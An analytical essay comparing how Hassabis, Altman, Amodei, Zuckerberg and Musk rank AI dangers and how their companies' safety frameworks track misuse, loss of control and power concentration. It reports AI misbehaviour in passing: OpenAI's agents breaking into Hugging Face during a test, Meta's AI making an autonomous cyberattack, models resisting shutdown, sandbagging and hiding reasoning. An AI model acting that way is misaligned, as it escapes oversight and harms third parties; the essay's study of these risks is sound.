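Job loss worries him less than it does Amodei. He told Perrigo that he expected disruption but thought people would end up with better jobs overall, at least until AGI. By January 2026 he had noticed slower hiring at Google DeepMind, especially of interns and other beginners, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). Even then, the loss of meaning and purpose troubled him more than the loss of income, which he thought was easier to solve. Shortly before his July essay, a group of AI researchers and economists published a letter warning of massive job losses. He did not sign it, according to The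 Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. In the essay, he asks what economic models people will need after AGI but never mentions unemployment.

Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he leaves such questions until later because people must first get the technology right, then the economics, and then the philosophical questions about how to live. Amodei ordered his January essay in a similar way, but he counts the later problems as risks, whereas Hassabis mostly calls them questions. The problems need not arrive in that order, however. Google DeepMind was already hiring fewer beginners while the control of advanced AI remained unsolved.

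Power concentration is the largest gap in the risks Hassabis names. He includes rogue nations among the bad actors, but that does not cover a respected government or an AI company that uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else. Amodei, by contrast, names AI companies among the dangerous actors.

Perrigo suggested to Hassabis that citizens won democracy largely because they could withhold their labor and threaten to overthrow the state, and that AGI might take away both powers. "Maybe," Hassabis replied, adding that democracy has problems and that something better might replace it. Amodei treats almost the same argument as one of his main reasons for alarm. Hassabis accepted that some people would still want power in a world of plenty, and said that politics would have to deal with it.

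At Stanford, Hassabis said it would be wrong for only a few people, companies or nations to benefit from AI. This concern is about sharing wealth and doesn't address who would control the systems. His July essay doesn't discuss a seizure of power, but it is far shorter than Amodei's and mostly about testing models, so the omission alone is weak evidence. His answers to Perrigo are better evidence that he gives the danger little weight.

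### Google DeepMind's own categories

Google DeepMind's researchers use a longer list. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper of April 2025, Rohin Shah and colleagues at the company distinguish four kinds of risk:

- **Misuse:** a user tells an AI system to do harm against its developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly does something its developer did not intend.
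- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without realizing it, for example by overloading a power line that needs repair.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the way many people, organizations and AI systems interact, and no single one of them is at fault.

The researchers concentrate on misuse and misalignment, which correspond closely to Hassabis's two risks. His pair is therefore a fair summary of what the company's safety researchers work on, but they also recognize others, such as structural risks, which would include racing. Their definition of misuse has a gap like the one in Hassabis's phrase "bad actors". It covers only uses that go against the developer's intent, so it would exclude a developer using its own AI to seize power.

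Google DeepMind's frontier safety framework is its published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The September 2025 version sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation, meaning AI that could change people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale. It also sets thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The company also addresses models that might resist attempts to correct them or shut them down. Harmful manipulation doesn't clearly fit Hassabis's usual examples, which are mostly weapons and hacking. The framework has no thresholds for job loss or for a government's use of AI to dominate its citizens, which is understandable because the rules work by testing single models.

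The tests Hassabis proposed in July cover similar risks. His standards body would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around guardrails.

### Google's other voices

Google's executives tend to speak of risk and opportunity together. In a November 2024 opinion piece for Fortune, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that people must be "both bold and responsible" and expressed confidence that human ingenuity would solve the challenges with enough time and care. Hassabis said the same in his July essay, but added that people were not giving themselves that time "as a field and as a wider society".

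Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, talks mostly about products. When he announced Hassabis's new role in August 2026, he wrote to employees about Gemini's 950 million monthly users and the company's "momentum", in a message reproduced in The Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*. A reorganization memo is weak evidence of what he fears, however, and he has not denied the danger. On Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025, he called the underlying risk of an AI catastrophe fairly high, but said he was optimistic because he expected humanity to unite against the threat as it grew. Nobody can check that prediction in advance.

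At the end of a Google conference in May 2026, Hassabis said that people were standing "in the foothills of the singularity", meaning the start of a new era brought about by AGI. His interviewer at Stanford suggested that Google's press team might not have liked the phrase. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* reports that Pichai nevertheless used it in his August memo, and called the work of shaping AGI vitally important "to Alphabet and humanity".

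### What suits Google and what does not

Naming misuse and loss of control suits Google. Both sound like engineering problems that a careful company with secure servers can manage, and Google sells some of the remedies. Hassabis told Perrigo that his company had a moral duty to work on cyber defense and biosecurity because it was the best in the world at them, and Pichai mentioned a new cyber model among the signs of success in his August memo.

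The dangers Hassabis leaves out would raise harder questions for Google. It has more personal data and more users than almost any other company, so a warning about corporate power would be partly a warning about Google. When Perrigo asked how an assistant that knows everything about its user would fit with Google's advertising business, Hassabis said that people would choose whether to use it and that Google would keep their data separate and encrypted. He also did not dwell on power when they discussed the military. Google promised him in 2014 that it would not use DeepMind's technology for weapons, and it now sells AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel. Hassabis denied that he had compromised and said that democracies could no longer take the success of their values for granted.

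Timnit Gebru, who studied the ethics of AI at Google, lost her job in 2020 after a conflict over a paper on bias and other existing harms. Futurism mentioned the case when it questioned how seriously Google took Hassabis's warnings.

But corporate caution doesn't explain his choice of two risks well. He named both in 2023, and in 2022 he had already told Perrigo that AI developers should not move fast and break things. He says things a cautious company would avoid, such as that AGI should have come a decade later, or that the big laboratories' own future models, and not only open-source ones, will be dangerous. The rules he proposed in July would apply to Gemini and could eventually keep a model that failed its tests out of the American market. Some of the warnings he leaves out would even help him against rivals. A warning about Chinese AI dominance, for example, would suit a company that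 sells to the Pentagon.

A simpler explanation is his background. Hassabis calls himself a scientist first, and he sorts dangers by whether researchers can work on them. He told Perrigo that he had not spent much time on how to distribute wealth after AGI, and that economists should. He has also accused some of his peers of speaking with far too much certainty, and suspects that they shape part of their messaging to raise money. That criticism is easier to make at Google, which can pay for AI out of its advertising profits.

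The record does not show Google giving anything up because of Hassabis's warnings. He has mainly offered proposals, whereas Amodei can point to a delayed model. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its expected launch in June 2026, but AFP did not connect the delay with safety. Kavukcuoglu has overseen Gemini's development since August, so Hassabis can now warn more freely, but his warnings commit Google to less.

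## How Sam Altman and OpenAI describe the danger

Hassabis has named the same two risks since 2023, but Altman has changed his list several times. In February 2015, ten months before he and others founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more likely, but he doubted that a virus could kill everyone. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023 he signed the extinction statement, but he also talked about more immediate harms. Cybersecurity was one of the main ones he raised in an interview with Nick Thompson, the head of The Atlantic, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)*.

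### Three categories at the Federal Reserve

Altman gave his clearest ranking on July 22, 2025, at a Federal Reserve conference on the rules for large banks. Michelle Bowman, the central bank's vice chair for supervision, interviewed him, and near the end a guest from the financial company IntraFi asked what kept him up at night. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he named "three sort of scary categories":

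- **Misuse by an enemy.** A "bad guy" gets superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before everyone else has a version strong enough to defend them. He might design a bioweapon, shut down the American power grid or rob the financial system.
- **Loss of control.** The AI doesn't want people to turn it off and stops them, as in a science-fiction film.
- **Accidental takeover.** The AI never rebels, but people come to depend on systems that are smarter than they are and that they cannot understand.

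Altman directly compared only two of these dangers, saying loss of control concerned him less than misuse, though it would be "a very grave concern if it came to pass". He may have been judging by how much people were doing about each. He said OpenAI and other companies did a lot of work to prevent loss of control, but complained that the world was "not taking us seriously" about the models' biological and cyber abilities.

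Altman spent longest on accidental takeover, which he explained through chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone. Then computers improved so much that the person only made the moves worse. This took years, not the two or three months Altman said. He feared that something similar would happen to human decisions. He said it was already common for young people to tell ChatGPT everything and do whatever it advised. One day, he said, a US president might be unable to improve on an AI's recommendation or understand it, and Altman himself might let AI run OpenAI.

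Altman said each step toward an accidental takeover "might be the right decision in any individual case". This makes such a takeover hard to prevent, because no single decision would look like a mistake. He raised a similar worry in October 2025, when he told the economist Tyler Cowen that accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025).

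### Power in too few hands

Altman's main theme in his 2026 speeches was the concentration of power. At a summit in New Delhi in February, he said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and called the democratization of AI "the only fair and safe path forward", according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*. Dataquest's *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres* quotes his closing statement that "we can either empower people or concentrate power." In June, he made a related appeal to G7 leaders in France, urging them not to cede their responsibilities to AI companies, as The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) reports.

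When he spoke at the Federal Reserve, Altman feared an enemy of the United States. By 2026 he thought the danger could also come from his own country or industry. Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* reports that one of his biggest concerns is a single company controlling AI's power, and says that OpenAI keeps its models closed. That is mostly true of its best models, though OpenAI has released two open-weight ones.

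The argument for wide access is that nobody can dominate people who have strong AI of their own. It is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biological attacks because, as Amodei argues, attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology.

Wide access also suits a company that sells AI to the general public. Altman has criticized people who are so nervous about the risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* contrasts this remark with Anthropic's more restrictive approach. His warnings about power can therefore also serve as criticism of a competitor.

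### The Security Council briefing

Altman briefed the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, France had called the meeting, which was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman spoke after the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. He said he largely agreed with Bengio but saw two main dangers rather than three.

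At a Council meeting the year before, Bengio had listed loss of control, malicious use and concentration of power, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*. If Bengio's list had not changed, Altman had dropped misuse, which he had put ahead of loss of control 14 months earlier.

At the U.N., Altman began with loss of control. The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”* quotes him as saying that AI might move "so fast that people can no longer follow what's happening or intervene when needed". This description covers two dangers he had kept separate at the Federal Reserve, AI that resists being switched off and the slow handover of decisions to AI, since people can no longer step in in either case. He also singled out recursive self-improvement as a reason for great caution, according to *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲* by IT之家, a Chinese technology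 site.

Altman also said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model unless they can make a very strong case that people will be able to control it. He said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. A rule against any catastrophic risk is hard to apply because nobody can show that the risk is zero. Requiring a strong case could stop a training run, but only if someone outside the company judges the case.

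The second danger was that a person, company or country would use the most powerful models to "impose their worldview on everyone else". Altman warned that anyone who believes that only they can be trusted with AI "can use that belief to justify almost anything else". He named nobody, but Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic that month, had described his former colleagues in similar terms. Coxon wrote that they "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", according to Arab News' *Why has the AI race reached the UN Security Council?*. He also said that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

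Altman asked governments for three things:

- **Common standards.** National and international standards would measure what models can do, assess their risks, decide whether safeguards are adequate and preserve human oversight. Countries could then compare evidence and check one another's compliance.
- **Incident reports.** Companies would report failures quickly and accurately, so that others can learn from them before a disaster.
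- **Secure channels.** Governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure would share news of new vulnerabilities and threats.

The last request shows that he still had misuse in mind, although he no longer counted it among the main dangers. He also said that the standards should not protect established companies or favor either open or closed models, and he left each government to decide how to put them into law. Bengio went further and called for licenses for frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. The United States opposed even a modest global system. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026) in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security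 Council that it could be*.

### How Amodei's speech differed

Amodei also named two main risks at the session, but his were misuse and loss of control, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). His example of misuse was bioterrorists making weapons. He asked the Council to begin with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted countries to be able to verify one another's commitments and to use common standards to test models for both risks. Many of Altman's requests were similar, but IT之家's account of his speech includes no comparable ban.

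The difference is odd, because in January Amodei had ranked the seizure of power above attacks by small groups. Borenstein and Peltz report that he joined Altman in asking the world to keep AI's power out of the hands of one company or country, but he didn't make it one of his two risks. The audience is probably the reason. In January Amodei had put the Chinese Communist Party at the top of his list of dangerous actors, and China has a permanent seat on the Council, whereas any government can oppose bioterrorism. Altman could raise concentrated power there because he didn't accuse any country of seeking it.

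Altman also took a different tone from Amodei, who said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. According to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), Altman offered a "middle path" between blind optimism and "doomerism" and complained that some statements by people who build AI were "so dystopian that they sound like the plot of bad science-fiction movies". However, his own 2015 statement was as dystopian as anything Amodei said that day.

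### What he expects society to absorb

Altman treats several other harms as manageable. When Bowman asked him how regulators should think about risk, he talked about hallucinations, in which a model states false things as fact, and prompt injection, in which an outsider tricks a model into revealing private information. He said OpenAI had been able to "go through these risks carefully and manage them". When asked about biased credit decisions, he said well-built AI could reduce bias because people are biased too.

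Altman describes job loss mostly as a downside that comes with progress. He told the conference that entire classes of jobs would disappear, and said people who call customer support would be talking to an AI "and that's fine". But he expected new jobs to appear, as they had after earlier inventions, and joked that people a century from now would have jobs that don't look like real work. He made one large exception for robots, which he expected to arrive in three to seven years and to be "a really big thing for society to reckon with".

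Bowman raised the subject of fraud, but Altman's answer was much more alarmed than her question. He said he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a customer's voice as proof of identity, and that he expected a "significant impending fraud crisis" because AI can imitate anyone.

At the Federal Reserve, Altman discussed fraud, jobs and catastrophe in response to questions. In his 2026 speeches, where he chose the subject, he talked about concentrated power and, by September, loss of control. Prepared speeches are better evidence of what he wants to emphasize, although advisers may help write them.

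### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, lists the dangers the company tracks. The first version, published in December 2023, covered four kinds of dangerous ability: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act and survive without human help.

In April 2025, OpenAI cut its tracked categories to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and the "Critical" level if it could open new ones. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In September 2026, it rated a model Critical in cybersecurity for the first time.

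The revision made self-improvement its own category and removed persuasion, which OpenAI said it would address through usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning, instead of the framework. To be tracked, a danger had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats and several forms of autonomy to a list of subjects for further research, which also includes sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test.

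| Risk | Altman, July 2025 | Altman, September 2026 | Framework, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons and cyberattacks | Ranked above loss of control | Not one of his two dangers | Tracked |
| Loss of control | Ranked below misuse | Named first | Partly tracked, through self-improvement |
| Gradual handover to AI | "Quite scary" | Part of loss of control | Not tracked |
| Power concentration | Only in the hands of an enemy | Named second | Not tracked |

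The framework matches what Altman told the bankers better than what he told the Security Council, partly because it sets rules for individual models, as Google DeepMind's framework does. OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion is harder to explain. Three months later, Altman warned that society might drift wherever AI advised, and in October he told Cowen that accidental persuasion worried him more than a deliberate takeover. The old category mainly covered models that could change people's minds on purpose, so it would not have covered everything he feared. But his worry also does not meet the framework's criteria for tracking, because the change would be gradual rather than sudden and very difficult to measure.

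The April 2025 version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Even with those conditions, the clause fits poorly with Altman's statement to the Council, quoted in Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*, that beating competitors is "not a reason to make rash decisions".

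### The chief scientist's order

In a livestream with Altman in October 2025, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, divided safety into five layers. The first was value alignment, or what an AI system fundamentally cares about. The next four were whether it follows people's instructions, is reliable, and withstands attempts to manipulate it, and whether the security around it limits the damage. He also said OpenAI tries not to train models on how their written reasoning looks, because a model punished for bad thoughts may learn to hide them.

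Pachocki's five layers are mostly about whether the AI itself behaves well. They barely cover the threat from a terrorist or hostile state, which Altman had ranked above loss of control three months earlier. By September 2026 Altman had moved closer to Pachocki's emphasis, naming loss of control first and speaking of keeping AI aligned with human values. The layers describe a technical research program and do not include power concentration. In the same livestream, the two men set out OpenAI's plan to automate AI research, a development that Altman later asked the Council to treat with great caution.

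### The case for gradual release

Altman's best argument for OpenAI's approach is that nobody can predict how society will respond to AI. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a February 2023 essay, he wrote that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write rules. If a company worked in secret until its AI was superhuman, everyone would have to adjust at once, and the company would have learned nothing from smaller mistakes. In New Delhi he described resilience as a core safety strategy, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). On this view, people learn to withstand AI's harms partly by living with weaker versions of it.

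Altman gave the bankers the example of ChatGPT in schools. OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, and some school districts had banned it within a week. By the middle of January, he said, principals and superintendents were calling the bans a huge mistake because students were using ChatGPT to learn. Teachers could hardly have worked this out from a research paper. He also argued that holding back a technology does not stop others from releasing it, and said of voice imitation, "Some bad actor is going to release it."

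Altman's other examples weaken the case for releasing each model early. Two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, he said, schools had changed their curriculums less than he had hoped and still set a lot of take-home essays. Some financial institutions still trusted voice recordings, although AI had "fully defeated" them. If AI improves faster than schools and banks can make even these fairly simple changes, early releases warn people but do not get them to adapt in time.

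Gradual release also cannot protect against a model that does harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The rule Altman proposed at the Security Council would address this danger better, because companies would have to make their case before training a model. In his 2023 essay, Altman had allowed for such a change, writing that OpenAI would significantly alter its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted.

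### Does the message change with the audience?

At a US Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the threat AI poses to humanity, suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman then said it was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. Two weeks later he signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, a stronger warning than he had given the senators.

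Altman's statements of July 2025 fit the charge less well. Two days after the Federal Reserve conference, Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as ‘this weird emergent thing’*, reported on his appearance on comedian Theo Von's podcast, where Altman said, "No one knows what happens next." He had used the same words with the bankers when Bowman asked about jobs. He also told the bankers about bioweapons, machines that refuse to be switched off and a president who cannot understand the advice he follows, so he was not saving the frightening material for a popular podcast.

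Altman's tone about AI risk seems to depend more on the question than on the audience. In the same room on the same afternoon, he sounded calm when a regulator asked about risks in government use of AI, and alarmed when a guest asked what kept him awake. Quoting only one answer could make him look complacent or terrified.

Neither the audience nor the question explains why Altman no longer listed misuse among the main dangers. The Security Council deals with weapons, and Amodei warned it about bioterrorism on the same day, so Altman could have repeated what he told the bankers about an enemy with a bioweapon. Instead he warned about concentrated power, as he had in New Delhi seven months earlier.

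## What Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk warn about

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had been warning about concentrated power since at least 2024, before Altman made it a main theme of his speeches in 2026. Zuckerberg concludes that giving everyone the strongest AI is safest. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, has warned since 2014 that AI might destroy humanity, but he now builds AI himself.

### Zuckerberg's case for giving AI to everyone

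Zuckerberg published the letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, then Meta's strongest open-weight model. The letter divides AI harm into unintentional harm, which ranges from bad health advice to a machine that pursues its goals at humanity's expense, and intentional harm by bad actors. He argued that open models reduce unintentional harm because anyone can inspect them. He also argued that they help against bad actors because governments and large companies have more computing power than criminals and can get more out of the same model.

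In July 2026 Meta ran an advertisement saying "Call us optimists". Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) describes it as a contrast with competitors who promote fear. Meta published Zuckerberg's fullest statement, *The Future is for Everyone*, on August 10. He uses the phrase "balance of power" 23 times in about 6,500 words, by PPC Land's count. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said centralization worried him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about".

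He thinks nobody can align a single superintelligence with human values, because people want incompatible things and the system would have to favor some of them. Competing interests limit one another in a democracy or a market, and he wants superintelligent agents to do the same. Each person would have an agent that serves their goals, and no agent would be strong enough to dominate.

Zuckerberg illustrates this with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when he was wrong. If everyone had one, Zuckerberg expects courts would be fairer than they are today. He makes the same argument about hacking. One person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost any system, but if everyone had them, people would find and repair the weak points.

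PPC Land points out that these examples leave out the middle case, in which access is wide but unequal. Meta's own plans would produce that case, because it promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to buy more computing power. Someone who could afford far more computing power than their opponent might again have the better lawyer.

The examples, like Altman's case for wide access, are less convincing for biology, where attackers have the advantage. Zuckerberg asks for "additional humility" about biological and chemical risk. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem. He would rather control physical materials and speed up new treatments than limit knowledge, and he would change course if harmful examples appeared. He gives no threshold for changing course, and the first harmful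 example could itself be a catastrophe if it involved a contagious pathogen.

Zuckerberg's answer to criminals is to give defenders an advantage rather than equal access. He writes that society must ensure defenders always have more power and resources than bad actors, and sometimes better models. This is sensible, but it also gives the police and the military an advantage over ordinary citizens, and elsewhere in the essay he warns of government tyranny. He hopes to limit that danger by restricting individuals only when necessary and by giving agents a private mode that even Meta cannot see into.

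### Meta's changing position on open release

Zuckerberg's argument has changed little since 2024, but Meta has not followed it consistently in its releases. His support for open models was always conditional. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing them if a model's abilities changed so much that releasing it openly would be irresponsible. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 30, 2025), he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to release fewer open models.

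In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, a new flagship model, without publishing its weights. In August Zuckerberg announced that Meta would again release "some" open models. Meta opened Muse Glimmer, which needs less computing power, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Axios calls them the largest American open-source models.

Meta became more cautious in 2025, possibly because of growing danger. But that doesn't explain why it returned to open models a year later, when models were stronger and AI agents had just hacked Hugging Face. Zuckerberg's stated reason was that Meta's new AI laboratory was now "up and running".

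Competition is another possible reason. Fortune (2026) notes that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. TechCentral.ie reports that cheaper open models from Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had pushed American companies to cut prices. A company that is behind loses less by giving away what its rivals sell, and it can win over developers who might otherwise choose a Chinese model.

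The changes matter to Zuckerberg's safety argument because billions of people could rely on a free Meta agent that Meta alone controls. People who download an open-weight model can run and modify it themselves, but people who use an agent on Meta's servers depend on the company, which can change or withdraw it.

Zuckerberg also controls Meta because he holds a majority of its shareholder votes. He acknowledges the problem in the essay, writing that no one, including him, should be the sole decision-maker on superintelligence. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for its models and check each release against them. This goes further than a promise to be careful, but his votes decide who sits on the board.

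### What Zuckerberg says about loss of control

In the August essay, Zuckerberg devotes two sections to control of AI and grants that it could put "humanity in peril", though he never uses the word "extinction". He thinks the greatest danger would come from leading laboratories that train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He proposes having many agents with different owners, and several companies whose models have different values, so that they keep one another in check.

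This works only if the agents are independent enough to oppose one another. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated. They came from one company and one test, so agents with different owners might not do the same. But if billions of people used agents built on a handful of models, a flaw in one model could affect hundreds of millions of agents at once.

Zuckerberg also argues that people won't trust agents that act against their interests, so once billions of people use and scrutinize them, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". Wide use would be good evidence that agents handle everyday tasks well, because their owners would notice many of the mistakes. It would be much weaker evidence about a system that understood more than its owner and could hide what it was doing.

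Zuckerberg's most alarming passage is about recursive self-improvement. He writes that any company that refuses to let its AI improve itself will fall behind. A self-improving system might get 100 times more intelligence from each gigawatt, and could then outmatch everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power. He proposes that companies devote a "significant majority" of computing power to goals that people set.

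Zuckerberg's own figure shows why a majority of the world's computing power may not be enough. If the self-improving system had 5% of that power and used it 100 times as efficiently as everyone else, it would have more than five times the effective computing power of the other 95%. The majority would protect people only if their agents quickly got the same improvements. He says rivals copy innovations within months, but a system that improves itself fast enough might not give them that much time.

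Even so, Zuckerberg is more relaxed about self-directed AI than Amodei is. He writes that it is not inherently harmful for an AI system to direct its own goals, as long as people hold more power overall. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait before they use a new frontier model to build the next one.

### The Muse delay

In a post on X on September 15, 2026, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security". According to Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, he presented the delay as proof that a company can slow down without an industry-wide agreement. Meta had not asked its rivals to wait, and he called the delay "clearly the right thing for people and for us".

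The delay is better evidence that Zuckerberg takes safety seriously than anything in his essays, because it set Meta back. But he cited it while arguing against a coordinated slowdown, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that time Meta would have needed anyway.

Zuckerberg says companies have good reasons of their own to be careful, because users don't want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for harm. Those incentives work best for failures that customers notice and courts can trace to one company. They are much weaker for a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who aren't customers and cause more damage than the company could pay for.

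The delay is also somewhat at odds with the August essay, in which he wrote that any policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership. He was objecting to compulsory delays, and he acknowledged that taking more time might be safer when the American lead was large enough. Meta is also not in the lead, so its delay set the country back less than a delay at OpenAI or Anthropic would have. Still, Meta delayed for several months, and he described the decision as part of its "day-to-day work".

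Zuckerberg's 2025 text mentions only "novel safety concerns" and does not name bioweapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or racing. His 2026 essay covers all the main risks except racing. He discusses bioweapons, cyberattacks and job loss mostly to say that people can manage them, and he expects AI to create jobs over time. He describes competition with China and between companies in detail, but as a reason to build faster. In September he came closer to treating racing as a danger when he urged companies to use most of their computing power for products instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement". ABC News reports that Meta, like Anthropic, disclosed in 2026 that its own AI had carried out an autonomous cyberattack, which the August essay does not mention.

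### Musk's odds of extinction

On August 2, 2014, Musk wrote on Twitter that people needed to be "super careful with AI" because it was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Minval Politika's *Маск забил тревогу из-за ИИ* reports that he reposted the message in September 2026 with the words "12 years ago". laSexta's *Musk respalda a sus rivales de Anthropic y OpenAI* reports that he also posted at the time that there was a small chance AI could kill everyone.

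Musk's estimate of the chance that AI will end humanity has barely changed. At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, he put it at "about 10% or 20% or something like that", as quoted in TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)*. That October, while xAI was looking for new investors, he called AI "a significant existential threat", Fortune (2024) reports. He again said 10 to 20% in March 2025 and in a July 2026 interview with The Economist, according to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'*.

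Musk's range stayed the same across these statements while AI improved enormously, so it looks more like a way of expressing serious concern than a forecast he revises. What the number measures is also unclear, because he has applied it to the end of humanity and reporters have applied it to catastrophe in general. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts his figure next to Amodei's 25%, which was for things going very badly, not for extinction. A closer comparison is Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

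In the Economist interview of July 23, 2026, Musk predicted that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of humanity in about five years and that humans would no longer be in charge within ten, but he thought "incredible abundance for all" was the more likely outcome. He seems to expect people to lose control in most futures, including the good ones, and his 10 to 20% estimate appears to be the chance that AI then does something terrible. Amodei and Altman consider losing control itself a disaster. Musk said he could see no way to stop the momentum.

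At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles that September, someone asked him whether everyone would be dead in ten years, and he joked that everyone will die someday. When asked how AI could threaten humanity, he suggested that it might take over military systems and order a nuclear launch, according to Cumhuriyet.

Musk also proposed that leading companies test one another's models before release, and thought China might agree to take part. Garcia (2026) notes in *Elon Musk on AI* that he had made a similar suggestion to The Economist. This testing would let competitors examine xAI's models, so it would require more of his company than his reply to Amodei's call for a slowdown, "Dario is right". Grech (2026) remarks in *Dario Is Right* that the reply required nothing of Musk.

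Press accounts of these 2026 statements don't mention bioweapons, and cyberattacks come up only because the Hugging Face attack showed that AI can escape its restrictions. Musk does talk about AI replacing human labor, but as a benefit that will bring a "universal high income". He treats competition between countries as a reason why nobody can stop, not as something that makes xAI's own work more dangerous. In these accounts, he does not name a seizure of power by people among his main fears, but reporters chose what to include, and he has raised that fear before. Emails from 2017, made public through his lawsuit against OpenAI, show that he was afraid Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". His co-founder Ilya Sutskever replied that OpenAI's proposed structure could make Musk a dictator.

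### Truth-seeking as a safety method

Musk's answer to the danger is to build AI that cares about the truth. In April 2023 he told Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, that an AI trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. He accused other companies of training their models to be politically correct, which he regards as teaching them to lie.

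Musk thinks biased training could become deadly because a powerful system might follow a bad rule to its logical end. His favorite example is a Google chatbot that would not misgender a celebrity even to prevent a nuclear war. According to Founderboat (2025), an anonymous write-up that is not a reliable record of his words, he also worries that billions of people will mistake a politically slanted AI for an objective authority. Whoever trains the model could then shape what those people believe, which is a form of power concentration.

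The argument is partly sound, because people can supervise an honest system more easily than one that hides what it thinks. Researchers at rival companies also study deception. But an AI can seek the truth without caring about people. Biologists, for example, are curious about mice and still kill them in experiments. A system could know everything about humans and still put the land and energy they need to other uses.

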